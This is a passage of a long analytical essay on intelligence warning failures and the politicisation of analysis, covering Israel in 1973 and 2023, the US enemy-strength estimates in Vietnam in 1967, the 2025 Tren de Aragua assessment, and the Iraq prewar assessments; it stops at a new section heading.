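Ministers also lacked information that Military Intelligence had. The special collection system that Zeira had refused to switch on consisted of listening devices on Egyptian communication lines. By Uri Bar-Joseph's account, Dayan and Elazar believed that the devices were working and were reassured because no warning came from them. On the evening of 5 October, Israel intercepted a diplomatic message that attributed the Soviet departures to a coming Egyptian and Syrian attack. Zeira held it back overnight. Meir and her closest advisers had put the situation on the agenda for the cabinet's regular meeting on Sunday 7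 October, but the war began on Saturday.

Israel's leaders did prepare in case their analysts were wrong. In the days before the war they sent an extra armoured brigade to the Golan, which raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat argues that the Golan would have fallen without those tanks and the mobilisation that followed Marwan's warning. They were less careful on the Egyptian front, where the army held its tanks back until it was too late because it feared Egypt would mistake their movement for preparations to attack.

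### What the Agranat Commission changed

The commission, led by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, published its first findings in April 1974. It found that Military Intelligence had enough evidence to give a warning but forced the evidence to fit the conception. It recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and several intelligence officers. It did not hold Meir or Dayan personally responsible, which angered many Israelis, and Meir resigned later that month.

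The Agranat Commission's main complaint about the structure of Israeli intelligence was that national leaders had received only one assessment. The remedy, which the Jerusalem Post calls "intelligence pluralism", was to strengthen research in the Foreign Ministry, have the Mossad produce independent assessments, and set up a devil's advocate unit inside Military Intelligence. The unit is nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase for "the opposite is more likely". According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, the commission also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser.

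Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of Military Intelligence, took the post of adviser but resigned after a year because he had too few resources and the agencies would not cooperate. The intelligence scholar Avner Barnea recounts this in INSS's *Strategic Surprise* (2025) and says that no prime minister has appointed a successor. In 2003 a parliamentary committee under Yuval Steinitz proposed an intelligence unit in the prime minister's office, but the proposal was not carried out.

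Israel adopted some of the recommendations in part, as Jonathan Roll writes in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?* The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry got research staffs, and the devil's advocate unit still exists, so Barnea goes too far in concluding that none of the recommended changes happened. Roll blames institutional resistance and indecisive politicians for what Israel left undone.

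Pluralism had some effect while the memory of the war was fresh. Bar, a former senior intelligence officer, remembers the agencies competing to challenge each other's assumptions, partly to win the attention of politicians. It is harder to tell whether the competition made them more accurate. Barnea credits the Mossad with warning ministers a year in advance that the Shah of Iran would fall, which gave Israel time to stockpile oil, but Bar lists Israel among the countries that his fall surprised.

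### Jericho Wall

Hamas leaders began discussing a large-scale attack after their 2014 war with Israel, according to an army inquiry reported by DW. In 2016 Israel's defence minister, Avigdor Lieberman, signed a memorandum saying that Hamas intended to fight its next war inside Israel, seize communities and take hostages. In 2022 the army obtained a detailed Hamas plan of about 40 pages, which it code-named Jericho Wall. The plan began with a rocket barrage. Drones would disable the border's cameras and automated guns, and fighters would then break through at 60 points and overrun military bases, including the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which guards the border. Hamas followed the plan closely in October 2023, according to a New York Times investigation that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*.

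Intelligence officers briefed the heads of Military Intelligence and Southern Command on Hamas's invasion plan in May 2022. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, reports that in July the Gaza Division's intelligence officer told senior commanders that such an invasion was "the gravest threat" facing Israel's defenders. But the division also called the plan a "compass", meaning that it described a goal Hamas had not yet reached. Experts thought Hamas could send a few dozen attackers over the border, but the army now estimates that about 5,500 crossed in 2023.

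It was reasonable to doubt the plan in 2022, because armies write plans they never use and Israel had collected earlier versions of this one. But nobody ordered analysts to keep watching for signs that Hamas was becoming able to carry it out, which was much less reasonable. A later army panel found a "black hole" in the follow-up from August 2022 onwards, according to leaks reported by All Israel News. Ynetnews reports that Herzi Halevi, who was deputy chief of staff when the plan arrived and led the army in October 2023, first heard of it two weeks into the war.

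### Warnings that stopped inside the army

The clearest warning came from V, as the press calls her, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. On 6 July 2023 she wrote to other intelligence staff about a recent Hamas exercise. Dozens of commandos had rehearsed shooting down Israeli aircraft, capturing a kibbutz and a training base, and killing all the cadets there. They used the same line from the Quran that opens the Jericho Wall document. "It is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. A colonel in the Gaza Division praised her work, but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and suggested waiting patiently. V replied that fifty years earlier Israel had also faced a scenario that seemed imaginary. Some colleagues supported her.

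V's July emails described what Hamas could do. They did not predict an imminent war or dispute the general view that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, did not want one. In late September or early October she went further, writing that Hamas was determined to carry out the plan and quoting the prophet Ezekiel on the watchman who sounds the alarm. When Aharon Haliva, the head of Military Intelligence, visited her unit, nobody raised her scenario. According to Ynetnews, the summary of the visit recorded that Sinwar had ordered calm.

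The soldiers who watched the Gaza fence through cameras, most of them young women doing their national service, saw the preparations. They reported drills against models of Israeli posts and a tank, daily drone flights, and men with maps who studied the ground and dug holes beside the fence. At first the men came once or twice a week, and later almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell cite press interviews in which one observer said her superiors called the men farmers, and another said a senior commander threatened her with a court-martial if she kept talking nonsense. These are survivors' recollections, but they agree with each other and with Unit 8200's intercepts.

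On 19 September a Unit 8200 document circulated in the Gaza Division describing plans to raid bases and settlements and take as many as 250 hostages, according to the Israeli broadcaster Kan (carried by Nordot); Hamas later took 251. Later that month a source in Gaza warned Shin Bet, the domestic security service, of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur. Shin Bet managers did not pass the warning on, reasoning that if an attack were really close, "we'll receive additional intelligence".

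### What reached ministers

The head of the army's devil's advocate unit wrote papers on 21 and 26 September 2023 arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He repeated the argument at a strategic assessment on 26 September and in front of Haliva the next day. In a letter of December 2023, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he said the papers went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". He wrote the letter after the attack, so it is weaker evidence than the papers themselves would be, and nobody has shown that any minister read the papers.

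Israel's leaders received other general warnings. In July 2023 the Israeli press reported that Military Intelligence had told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that Israel's enemies saw a historic weakness in its internal conflict over judicial reform. Brigadier General Amit Saar, who headed the research division, says he drafted a further emergency letter to Netanyahu and the security cabinet. He planned to send it after the holiday of Simchat Torah, which fell on 7 October.

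Egyptian officials say their intelligence chief called Netanyahu in late September to warn of "a terrible operation" from Gaza. Netanyahu's office denies it. The chairman of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee has confirmed that Egypt warned Israel a few days before the attack, though that does not establish whether Netanyahu himself received a warning.

No public evidence shows that Netanyahu or other senior ministers saw Jericho Wall before the attack, or that V's emails and the observers' reports reached them. Ministers had been warned that trouble was likely, but the evidence of how Hamas would attack appears to have stayed within the army.

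### The night of 6 to 7 October

Army investigators later counted five warning signs that evening and night, including suspicious movement among Hamas's rocket units and the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let fighters use their phones inside Israel. Shin Bet's own inquiry counted 45 cards and found that agents dismissed them because Hamas had activated a similar number a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2025). Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) instead reports that Hamas activated far more cards than before, over a wider area. In both accounts, earlier activations had turned out to be exercises.

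Officers also thought Hamas could simply be taking precautions, because leaks from a recent cabinet meeting suggested that Israel might assassinate the group's leaders. The border had been unusually quiet on Friday, after a summer of riots.

Halevi's staff woke him at about 3:30 a.m. He asked Military Intelligence to look at the evidence again without assuming that Hamas wanted quiet, the first publicly known request of this kind about Gaza from a senior commander. But he and the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, decided not to raise the alert for the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division. At 4:30 the head of Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a small team went south. Officials told Netanyahu's office and the defence minister's office during the night, but the two ministers' military secretaries did not wake them, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.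 The attack began at 6:29, and 157 of the 671 soldiers died fighting.

This decision looks bad even without hindsight. Barnea observes that the officers considered how likely an attack was but neglected how much harm it would do if they were wrong. The cost-loss rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose they put the chance of an invasion at only 1%, and an alert at dawn would save 100 lives if one came. The alert would then save one life on average, and it would mean waking several hundred soldiers early on a holiday. One battalion commander said afterwards that an hour's warning would have been enough.

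The officers also feared that visible preparations would show Hamas how Israel was listening. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that military investigators concluded the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources. They found that thinking was rigid and that no single person had the whole picture, but they found no negligence. No one briefed the air force commander, and Haliva knew of the signs but did not join the discussion.

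### Why the reform did not suffice

The Agranat reforms suited the failure of 1973, when Zeira overrode officers who disagreed with him. Bar-Joseph sees the opposite problem in 2023. He told Milshtein that most of the directorate was wrong, not only its head, and called this "intolerable conformity". V and her supporters were exceptions, as were the analysts who told Southern Command in September that Hamas was ready to escalate. But they were junior, and their superiors stopped the argument before it reached the people who wrote national estimates.

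Rival centres of analysis could not help much, because the Mossad and Shin Bet both wrote little about the threat from Gaza. The Mossad has no responsibility for the territory, and Shin Bet lost most of its access after Israel left in 2005. The government gave priority to Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank. So although several agencies could in principle assess Hamas, they all relied on the same belief that it was weak and wanted quiet.

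Israel also repeated one error from 1973 almost exactly. Leaders that year were reassured when listening devices reported nothing, but Zeira had not switched the devices on. In 2023 Shin Bet managers expected further reports if an attack was near, although Unit 8200 had decided in 2021 to stop collecting on Gaza at night and at weekends, and had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios. Hamas attacked on a Saturday morning, and its fighters carried handheld radios.

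The devil's advocate unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, the kind of decay Betts expected in reforms. More staff might not have made much difference, because the unit could send a paper to everyone who mattered, but nobody had to answer it or change anything. The devil's advocate questioned what Hamas wanted, while V had evidence of what it could do. Both arguments were circulating in late September and were much stronger together, but no published account describes anyone combining them.

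The most damaging difference between the two years was in how Israel deployed its forces, more than in analysis. In 1973 Israel's leaders accepted an estimate that war was unlikely but still more than doubled the number of tanks on the Golan. In 2023 they accepted a similar estimate and left so few troops on the Gaza border that its defence depended on a timely warning. Gat therefore wants forces strong enough to prevent a catastrophe even if no warning comes. Israel cannot keep its reserves mobilised all year, so this means maintaining a minimum defence rather than a permanent alert.

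### Who was to blame

Gat doubts that better analysts would have changed much. He lists 13 wars between 1904 and 1990 that began with an attempted surprise attack, and every attempt succeeded, whatever intelligence system the victim had. But the list has a selection bias, since it leaves out any attack that a government put off because it saw the other side was ready. Gat considers this objection but gives it too little weight. Barnea thinks Israel cannot know whether reform would have failed, since it never seriously tried the most important parts.

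Hanauer and Connell mainly blame leaders, both the politicians who shifted attention away from Gaza and the commanders who would not listen to their own analysts. The army's inquiries place more of the blame on the army itself. A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 earlier inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. According to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the panel concluded in November 2025 that the available intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". Israel National News reports that it named neglect of the Jericho Wall plan as one of six causes of the failure. The army then dismissed Haliva, Finkelman and the former head of operations from reserve duty, and opened a separate investigation into how officers had handled the plan.

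Netanyahu's share of the responsibility is the most disputed. Halevi and Haliva accepted theirs, but Netanyahu refused to, saying he would answer questions after the war. An unofficial civilian inquiry blamed him for ignoring warnings and for strengthening Hamas by letting money reach Gaza, and it also criticised the army and Shin Bet, according to Ynetnews' *Civilian inquiry blames Netanyahu, government for October 7 failures*. Much of what the public knows about the warnings comes from leaked military documents, which show more about what officers ignored than about what ministers ignored.

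In 1973 the government appointed the Agranat Commission within weeks of the war. After the 2023 attack, Netanyahu opposed an independent state commission and wanted politicians to choose the members. Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the newly elected parliament gave preliminary approval to a bill for a state commission, by 65 votes to 50. The bill must still pass three more votes. It comes from the party of Gadi Eisenkot, who is trying to form the next government and was the army's chief of staff from 2015 to 2019, while Hamas was developing its plan. The commission would have five members and a year to publish an interim report. It could also investigate what ministers read and heard in September 2023, which the army's inquiries could not.

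## Vietnam in 1967 and Venezuela in 2025: pressure on analysts to change the answer

Most of the Israeli officers who dismissed warnings in 1973 and 2023 sincerely believed that no attack was coming. In other cases, analysts reach an unwelcome conclusion and someone senior tries to get it changed. This happened in the United States in 1967, over the size of the enemy forces in Vietnam, and again in 2025, over a Venezuelan gang. Both times, the analysts' work contradicted a position the government had already taken publicly.

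### Why leaders do more than ignore an estimate

No law obliges an American president to follow an intelligence estimate, so ignoring one is easier than pressing analysts to change it, which can cause a scandal. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) argues that leaders take that risk to win arguments at home. A leader who has committed to a controversial policy has to defend it, and support from intelligence agencies is unusually persuasive because people assume they know secrets nobody else does. With their backing, the leader can oversell the policy, for instance by exaggerating a threat. The same assumption makes contrary analysis dangerous to the leader if it becomes public.

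This "oversell model" predicts that a leader who dislikes an estimate will usually ignore it before making a public commitment, and will be more likely to put pressure on the analysts afterwards. Rovner tests the model on three pairs of cases. The Johnson administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it, so the president's character alone cannot explain the change. Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford were very different presidents, but both their administrations politicized estimates of Soviet strategic weapons. The third pair is the American and British governments before the Iraq war. Rovner concludes that domestic politics explains the cases better than personalities or the organisation of the agencies do. But six cases are few, and a scholar who knows how each one ended can usually find an earlier commitment to explain it.

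### Four forms of pressure

Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked in the White House under Joe Biden and Donald Trump, describes four forms of politicization in *What They Want to Hear* (2026). Some are much easier to prove than others.

| Form | How it works | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | An official demands a different conclusion, or appoints someone who will deliver it | Emails, orders and differences between drafts |
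| Indirect pressure | Officials show which answer they want, for example by asking the same question repeatedly | A record of who asked what, how often, and which analysts lost access |
| Cherry-picking | Officials publicise the reports that suit them and keep the others secret | A comparison of public claims with the whole classified file, including dissents |
| Retaliation | Officials punish analysts for a conclusion, by dismissing them or revoking their security clearances | The timing, and whether officials can show any unrelated misconduct |

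Indirect pressure is the hardest to prove because asking analysts to revisit a question is often legitimate. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* makes this point and gives signs that a request has turned into pressure. An official might mock an analyst for missing something "obvious", or hold a meeting about changes without inviting the analyst. Pressure is also hard to prove because analysts who give way can tell themselves that they were persuaded.

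Cherry-picking may leave the analysis untouched, and Rovner counts it as a kind of neglect. The best-known example is the American government's use of intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003. In a more recent example, the White House released raw intelligence reports in July 2026 to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the intelligence agencies had concluded that Beijing "did not intend to try to affect the election". Curlee points out that one CIA note in the release lacked a date, an authoring office and a description of its sources, so readers could not tell how far to trust it.

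### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

By 1967 the American strategy in Vietnam was to kill or capture enemy soldiers faster than the Communists could replace them. Progress therefore depended on the enemy's total strength, which General William Westmoreland's command in Saigon put at just under 300,000. The total included regular troops, support units, political officials and irregulars (part-time guerrillas and village militia).

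Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, thought the command had badly undercounted the irregulars. In August 1966 he read a captured document that put the guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province at about 50,000, while the command's figure was under 5,000. Other documents showed similar gaps, and Adams came to believe that the true total was between 500,000 and 600,000. His figure was uncertain, because he was extrapolating from some provinces to the whole country and local Communist officials may have exaggerated their numbers. But the command's figure for irregulars was old and had little evidence behind it.

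The command had a reasonable argument for leaving the village militia out. It said an estimate of the enemy's ability to fight should count only people who could take part in an attack. Many of the militia's members were women, old people or teenagers. Most had no weapons, and they stayed in their own hamlets. Adams replied that the militia planted mines and booby traps that caused many American casualties. The command was also inconsistent, because it counted dead militia among the enemy's losses. Subtracting them from a total that had never included them would make the enemy seem to shrink faster than it did.

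There was also a political reason. In the summer of 1967 a draft estimate put the total at more than 420,000. Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington in August that the command had been projecting an image of success, and that the press would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the higher number. Abrams made the military argument in the same cable and may well have believed it. But his worry about the press applied whether or not the higher number was correct.

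### The compromise and the Tet Offensive

In September George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, Richard Helms, went to Saigon to settle the dispute. He cabled home that Westmoreland seemed to have given his staff what amounted to an order to keep the total below 300,000. Within days Carver accepted a compromise close to the command's position, and Helms approved it. The final estimate came out in November with these figures:

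| Category | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Regular troops | 118,000 |
| Support units | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 |
| Military total | 223,000–248,000 |
| Political officials, listed separately | 75,000–85,000 |
| Village militia | No figure |

Adding the political officials to the military total gives 298,000 to 333,000. The CIA had won higher figures for support units and political officials, but the overall count hardly moved because it no longer included the militia. The text did include an estimate that the militia might have numbered about 150,000 in early 1966. Adding them would have raised the total to between 448,000 and 483,000. A careful reader could work this out, though anyone in a hurry would see only the military total of about 250,000.

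Later that month Westmoreland told journalists in Washington that the end of the war was coming into view. On 30 and 31 January 1968 about 80,000 Communist troops attacked more than 100 cities and towns in the Tet Offensive. The enemy could have sent that many troops even if the command's figures were right, and few of the attackers were village militia, so Curlee goes too far in writing that the scale of the offensive exposed the suppressed numbers. Nor could analysts have predicted the date or the targets from a higher count. Tet did discredit the claim of steady progress that the lower count had supported, and the CIA soon resumed arguing for a higher total.

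The dispute fits Rovner's theory fairly well. By the autumn of 1967 the administration was publicly insisting that the war was going well, and a higher estimate of enemy strength would have undermined that claim. But the cables show pressure from the command more clearly than from President Johnson. In 1982 a CBS documentary accused Westmoreland of conspiring to hide the enemy's strength, and he sued for libel. His former intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, testified that in May 1967 Westmoreland had held back a report of higher figures because it would be a political bombshell. Westmoreland denied deceiving anyone, and the two sides settled in 1985 before the jury decided.

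### The question about Tren de Aragua

In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The council writes assessments on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies. Curlee, then a senior official on the National Security Council staff, passed on the question from Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. Its wording closely matched the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the government remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. If Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, controlled Tren de Aragua, the administration would have a legal basis for quickly deporting the gang's alleged members.

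On 26 February the council answered that he did not. A second version, dated 7 April, kept this judgment, saying that the government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) describes the gang as a set of small, loosely organised cells. It also notes that in 2023 the government drove the gang out of the prison it used as a base, although the leaders escaped, possibly with help from low-level officials.

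The analysts also relied on what they had not found. If Caracas were directing the gang, American agencies would expect to detect messages and payments, but they had found none that corroborated the claim. As with the Japanese fleet's radio silence in 1941, this absence is good evidence only if the agencies were likely to detect such communications or payments.

The FBI partly disagreed. Its analysts accepted that Venezuela was not directing the gang's operations in the United States, but thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. According to the Latin Times, the FBI based this view on statements by seven detained migrants and had medium confidence in it. Most other agencies did not find such reports credible, since detainees may have reasons to tell investigators what they want to hear.

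### The request to rewrite the assessment

On 15 March Trump issued a proclamation anyway, stating that the gang was acting at the direction of Maduro's government. At this stage the administration was only ignoring the assessment. On 20 March, The New York Times reported the council's conclusion.

Four days later Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, sent the article to the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and told him to "rethink" the assessment. Savage, Barnes and Haberman of The New York Times learned the wording of Kent's emails from people briefed on them. Kent wanted a version that reflected "basic common sense". He argued that flooding the United States with violent migrants was a hostile act even if Venezuela was not specifically directing the gang. On 3 April he asked for a rewrite "so this document is not used against the DNI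 or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. He also wanted more about Biden's border policy.

Collins accepted some of the edits but kept the main judgment. Kent was happy with the result and ordered it declassified, which led to its release on 5 May. The public could then see that it contradicted the president. On 13 May Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of intelligence experience.

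This sequence closely matches Rovner's prediction. The administration ignored the assessment while it was secret and pressed for changes once the contradiction became public. But Trump's long hostility to the intelligence agencies is also part of the explanation. On his first day back in office, before anyone had asked the council about Venezuela, he revoked the security clearances of 51 former officers. Personality may have mattered more in this case than in the ones Rovner studied.

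### Two accounts of the dismissals

Gabbard's office says Collins and Langan-Riekhof were the ones politicizing intelligence. In Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025), officials cite whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda. In a statement carried by Fox News, Gabbard had already accused the people who leaked the assessment of twisting it "to convey the exact opposite finding". Her office maintained that the gang was acting with the support of Maduro's government. She also moved the council into her own headquarters, saying this would prevent politicization.

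Some of this is defensible. "Support" is a weaker claim than "direction", and the council thought some officials might cooperate with the gang for money. CSIS also describes an innocent explanation for Kent's first request. He may have wanted an update, because nearly four weeks had passed since the original assessment and investigators had interviewed more detained migrants. Kent's defenders say he was trying to show more of what the agencies knew.

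But Trump's proclamation claimed that Maduro's government directed the gang, and the published memo confirmed what the newspapers had reported. The email of 3 April is especially hard to explain as a request for an update, because its stated reason for the rewriting was to protect Gabbard and the president. Gabbard's office told the Associated Press that the two officials were fired because they opposed Trump, but it offered no examples of the alleged misconduct.

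Critics also simplify the story. Curlee writes that Gabbard removed Collins when he held firm. Collins held firm on the judgment but accepted edits, and Kent liked the final version. The dismissals came a week after the memo's release, so public embarrassment may have mattered more than the refusal to change the answer.

Betts, in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, faults both sides but judges that abuses by Trump's side "far outweigh" lapses by intelligence staff. On the intelligence side, a review ordered by CIA director John Ratcliffe found that the agencies had rushed their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election and included a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. A bipartisan Senate committee nevertheless endorsed the assessment.

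Betts also suggests that fewer leaks would calm these disputes, because policymakers can tolerate dissent more easily when opponents cannot use it against them. The Venezuelan case supports this, since the pressure began after a leak. But people outside the government know what Kent wrote only because of another leak.

### How caution spreads

Two dismissals can influence thousands of analysts who never hear from the White House. An estimate passes through several people on its way to a leader, and each of them can soften it. Suppose five people handle an unwelcome judgment, and each leaves it intact 95% of the time. It reaches the leader unsoftened about 77% of the time (0.95^5). If the dismissals make each person slightly more careful, so that they leave it intact only 80% of the time, the figure falls to about 33% (0.8^5). These numbers are invented, but small changes in each person's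 behaviour can add up to a large effect in this way without anyone giving an order.

A leader who punishes unwelcome estimates also has less reason to trust a policy when no one objects to it. Suppose that 30% of policies are unsound and that analysts never object to a sound one. If 77% of justified objections reach the leader, a policy the leader hears no objection to has about a 9% chance of being unsound. If only 33% reach the leader, the chance is about 22%.

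Former officials described this kind of caution to RAND, a research organisation that studied trust in the intelligence agencies for the Pentagon. According to The Intercept, the study found that the agencies tend to introduce bias through self-censorship. One former official recalled a "culture of fear" and said, "The IC [intelligence community] gets tired of being bullied, then they withdraw." Another said that when the agencies were going to report Russian interference in an election, policymakers insisted on adding something about another country, such as Iran. During Trump's first term, some analysts softened assessments to avoid confrontation and accusations that they belonged to a "deep state".

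The same study gives examples from the Obama administration. John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, said superiors told analysts to avoid particular terms that might prompt criticism of the administration's policy. He also described "politicization by omission", where analysts leave out a subject because the results might displease their superiors. An omission is even harder to detect than a softened sentence, because there may be no earlier draft to compare with the final version.

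Curlee admits to giving in. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general sat down at Curlee's laptop an hour before a call with the president and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. He told Curlee to print what was left, and Curlee did. The general's edit was direct manipulation, but it worked because Curlee, a junior analyst, thought it safer not to object.

### How strong the evidence of self-censorship is

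There is good evidence that analysts feel pressure, but weaker evidence of how much it changes what they write. Verdict's *Who Trusts the Intelligence Community* (2024) reports that RAND interviewed only eleven former officials, and criticises the study for not measuring change over time. People who agree to talk about bias may also feel more strongly about it than those who decline. Still, the interviewees described similar behaviour under presidents of both parties, which makes it less likely that they were only complaining about Trump.

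In a 2015 survey, more than 65% of respondents at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted. But that figure includes editorial disagreements and conflicts with existing assessments as well as politicization, so it does not show how much of the problem was political.

The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity, who hears complaints about bias, also surveys staff every year. The journalist Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic, in a passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*, that the number worried about political influence has risen significantly since Trump's return. The agency has not published the results, and it is unclear how many people responded. Counting formal complaints would probably not give a better measure, because many analysts may not know where to complain.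 In a 2021–22 survey by the ODNI, before Gabbard led it, 37% of respondents across the agencies did not know what their own analytic ombudsman did.

A worried analyst may also write what the evidence supports. In April 2025, the council's analysts kept an unwelcome judgment under direct pressure, although nobody had yet lost a job over it. The dismissals, and the later removal of the Defense Intelligence Agency's director, may have made analysts less likely to do the same.

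Documents could show whether this has happened. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, by a former CIA manager, suggests watching whether analysts stop recording dissents in footnotes and whether assessments become more assertive, with fewer caveats. Someone with access to the files could count dissents before and after May 2025 and compare early drafts with finished assessments. The drafts would be better evidence, because fewer dissents might only mean that analysts agreed more often.

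In November 2026 Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January, said there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitate to write about controversial topics. In The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026), he also cites an official survey in which staff reported political pressure during 2025. The survey is not public, and Himes is a political opponent of the administration. His party plans to investigate whether analysts have censored themselves, and he is trying to get other internal reports declassified.

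## Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022: how a past error affects the next warning

In the months before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its intelligence agencies jointly wrote only three classified assessments of the country, according to The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right*. The first, from October 2002, wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President George W. Bush's administration used it to argue for war. The other two, from January 2003, described what would probably follow an invasion. They were largely right but had little effect.

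When American intelligence warned in late 2021 that Russia might soon invade Ukraine, officials in Paris and Berlin were skeptical, partly because it had been wrong about Iraq's weapons almost twenty years earlier.

### Who asked for the Iraq assessments, and who read them

| | October 2002 estimate | January 2003 assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Iraq's banned weapons | Iraq and its region after Saddam Hussein |
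| Who asked | Democrats in Congress | Richard Haass, head of policy planning at the State Department |
| Who saw it | A handful of members of Congress before they voted on the war | Scores of White House, security, diplomatic and congressional officials received them |
| Accuracy | A Senate inquiry rejected every major judgment about weapons | Largely right |
| Effect | Central to the public case for war | Little sign of any |

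Few people read the weapons estimate, the more influential document. Paul Pillar, then the national intelligence officer for the Near East, later wrote that only six senators and a few representatives looked at it before the vote. Neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, read all of it. The political scientist Daniel Nexon quotes the passage in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012). Pillar adds that the administration began its publicity campaign for the war before the agencies wrote the estimate, so the estimate can hardly have caused the decision. A British government memo from the summer of 2002, in a collection at the National Security Archive, records that Washington already saw military action as inevitable and that "intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The estimate put the agencies' authority behind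 a policy the administration had already chosen, which is what leaders want under Rovner's oversell model.

The administration also used only part of the agencies' analysis. According to Pillar, the agencies judged that only an American invasion was likely to make Saddam attack the United States with banned weapons or pass any to terrorists. That judgment weakened the case for war even if the weapons existed.

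In July 2004, a bipartisan Senate investigation found that the agencies had either "overstated" the evidence for Iraq's weapons or made claims the underlying intelligence did not support (Northern Nevada Business Weekly, *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*). One example was a supposed deal to buy uranium from Niger. State Department analysts suspected by October 2002 that the documents behind it were fake, but the CIA did not obtain and examine them until long after they were available. On 7 March 2003, the head of the international nuclear inspectors told the Security Council that the documents were forgeries (Arms Control Association, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The CIA agreed four days later, just over a week before the invasion.

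### What the January assessments said

Pillar wrote the two January assessments, according to NDN's *Intelligence reports predicted Iraq chaos*. One of them, the National Intelligence Council's *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003), looked three to five years ahead and described building a democracy as "a long, difficult, and probably turbulent process". It called Iraq a deeply divided society, with a significant chance that its groups would fight each other unless an occupying force prevented it. People who had suffered under Saddam would settle scores with those who had served him. If Baghdad lost control of the countryside, al-Qaeda could operate from remote areas. Iraqis would put up with foreign troops for the first weeks or months, while they needed food and order, but most would find an indefinite occupation unacceptable.

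Some of this was too hopeful. The council counted the weakness of political Islam as an advantage for democracy, but religious parties won Iraq's first elections after the war. It also thought oil production could rise from 2.4 to 3.1 million barrels a day within three months if the war left the oil facilities in reasonable shape. Still, a review the CIA later published called the work on post-Saddam Iraq "particularly insightful" and the weapons analysis seriously flawed.

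The Senate committee published both assessments in May 2007 with only minor redactions. Its Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said in the committee's release, *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report* (2007), that the agencies had given the administration "plenty of warning". Dianne Feinstein, another Democrat on the committee, said the report should also have concluded that the assessments were generally good and that policymakers had access to them, in comments quoted in The Nation's *Dems Wimp Out on Bush & Prewar Intelligence*. The Washington Times (2007) confirms that the assessments went to scores of officials, though those officials may not have read them.

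Bush answered that only some of the many warnings he received had come true, and that he had weighed the risks and rewards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges*. He had a point. A six-page CIA paper from August 2002, "The Perfect Storm", described in In These Times, listed the worst outcomes of an invasion, including anarchy, the breakup of Iraq and a surge in global terrorism. Iraq did not break up, and a leader learns little from such a list about which outcomes are likely.

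The January assessment was more useful than that because it identified the likely dangers, described a breakup of the country as unlikely, and said that an occupying force able to keep order could hold down the violence. Bush could have acted on it without giving up the war, by sending more troops or planning the occupation properly. But even that would have hurt him politically, because asking for a larger force and several years of money would have meant admitting that the war would be hard.

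The committee's last report, in June 2008, compared officials' speeches with the intelligence they had. It found that the intelligence did not support several specific claims about weapons (Crail, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). Four Republican members accused the Democrats of cherry-picking information themselves, and the White House called the report "a selective view" (Los Angeles Times, *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*). This dispute does not affect the January assessments, because anyone can now read them.

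### Was the weapons error honest?
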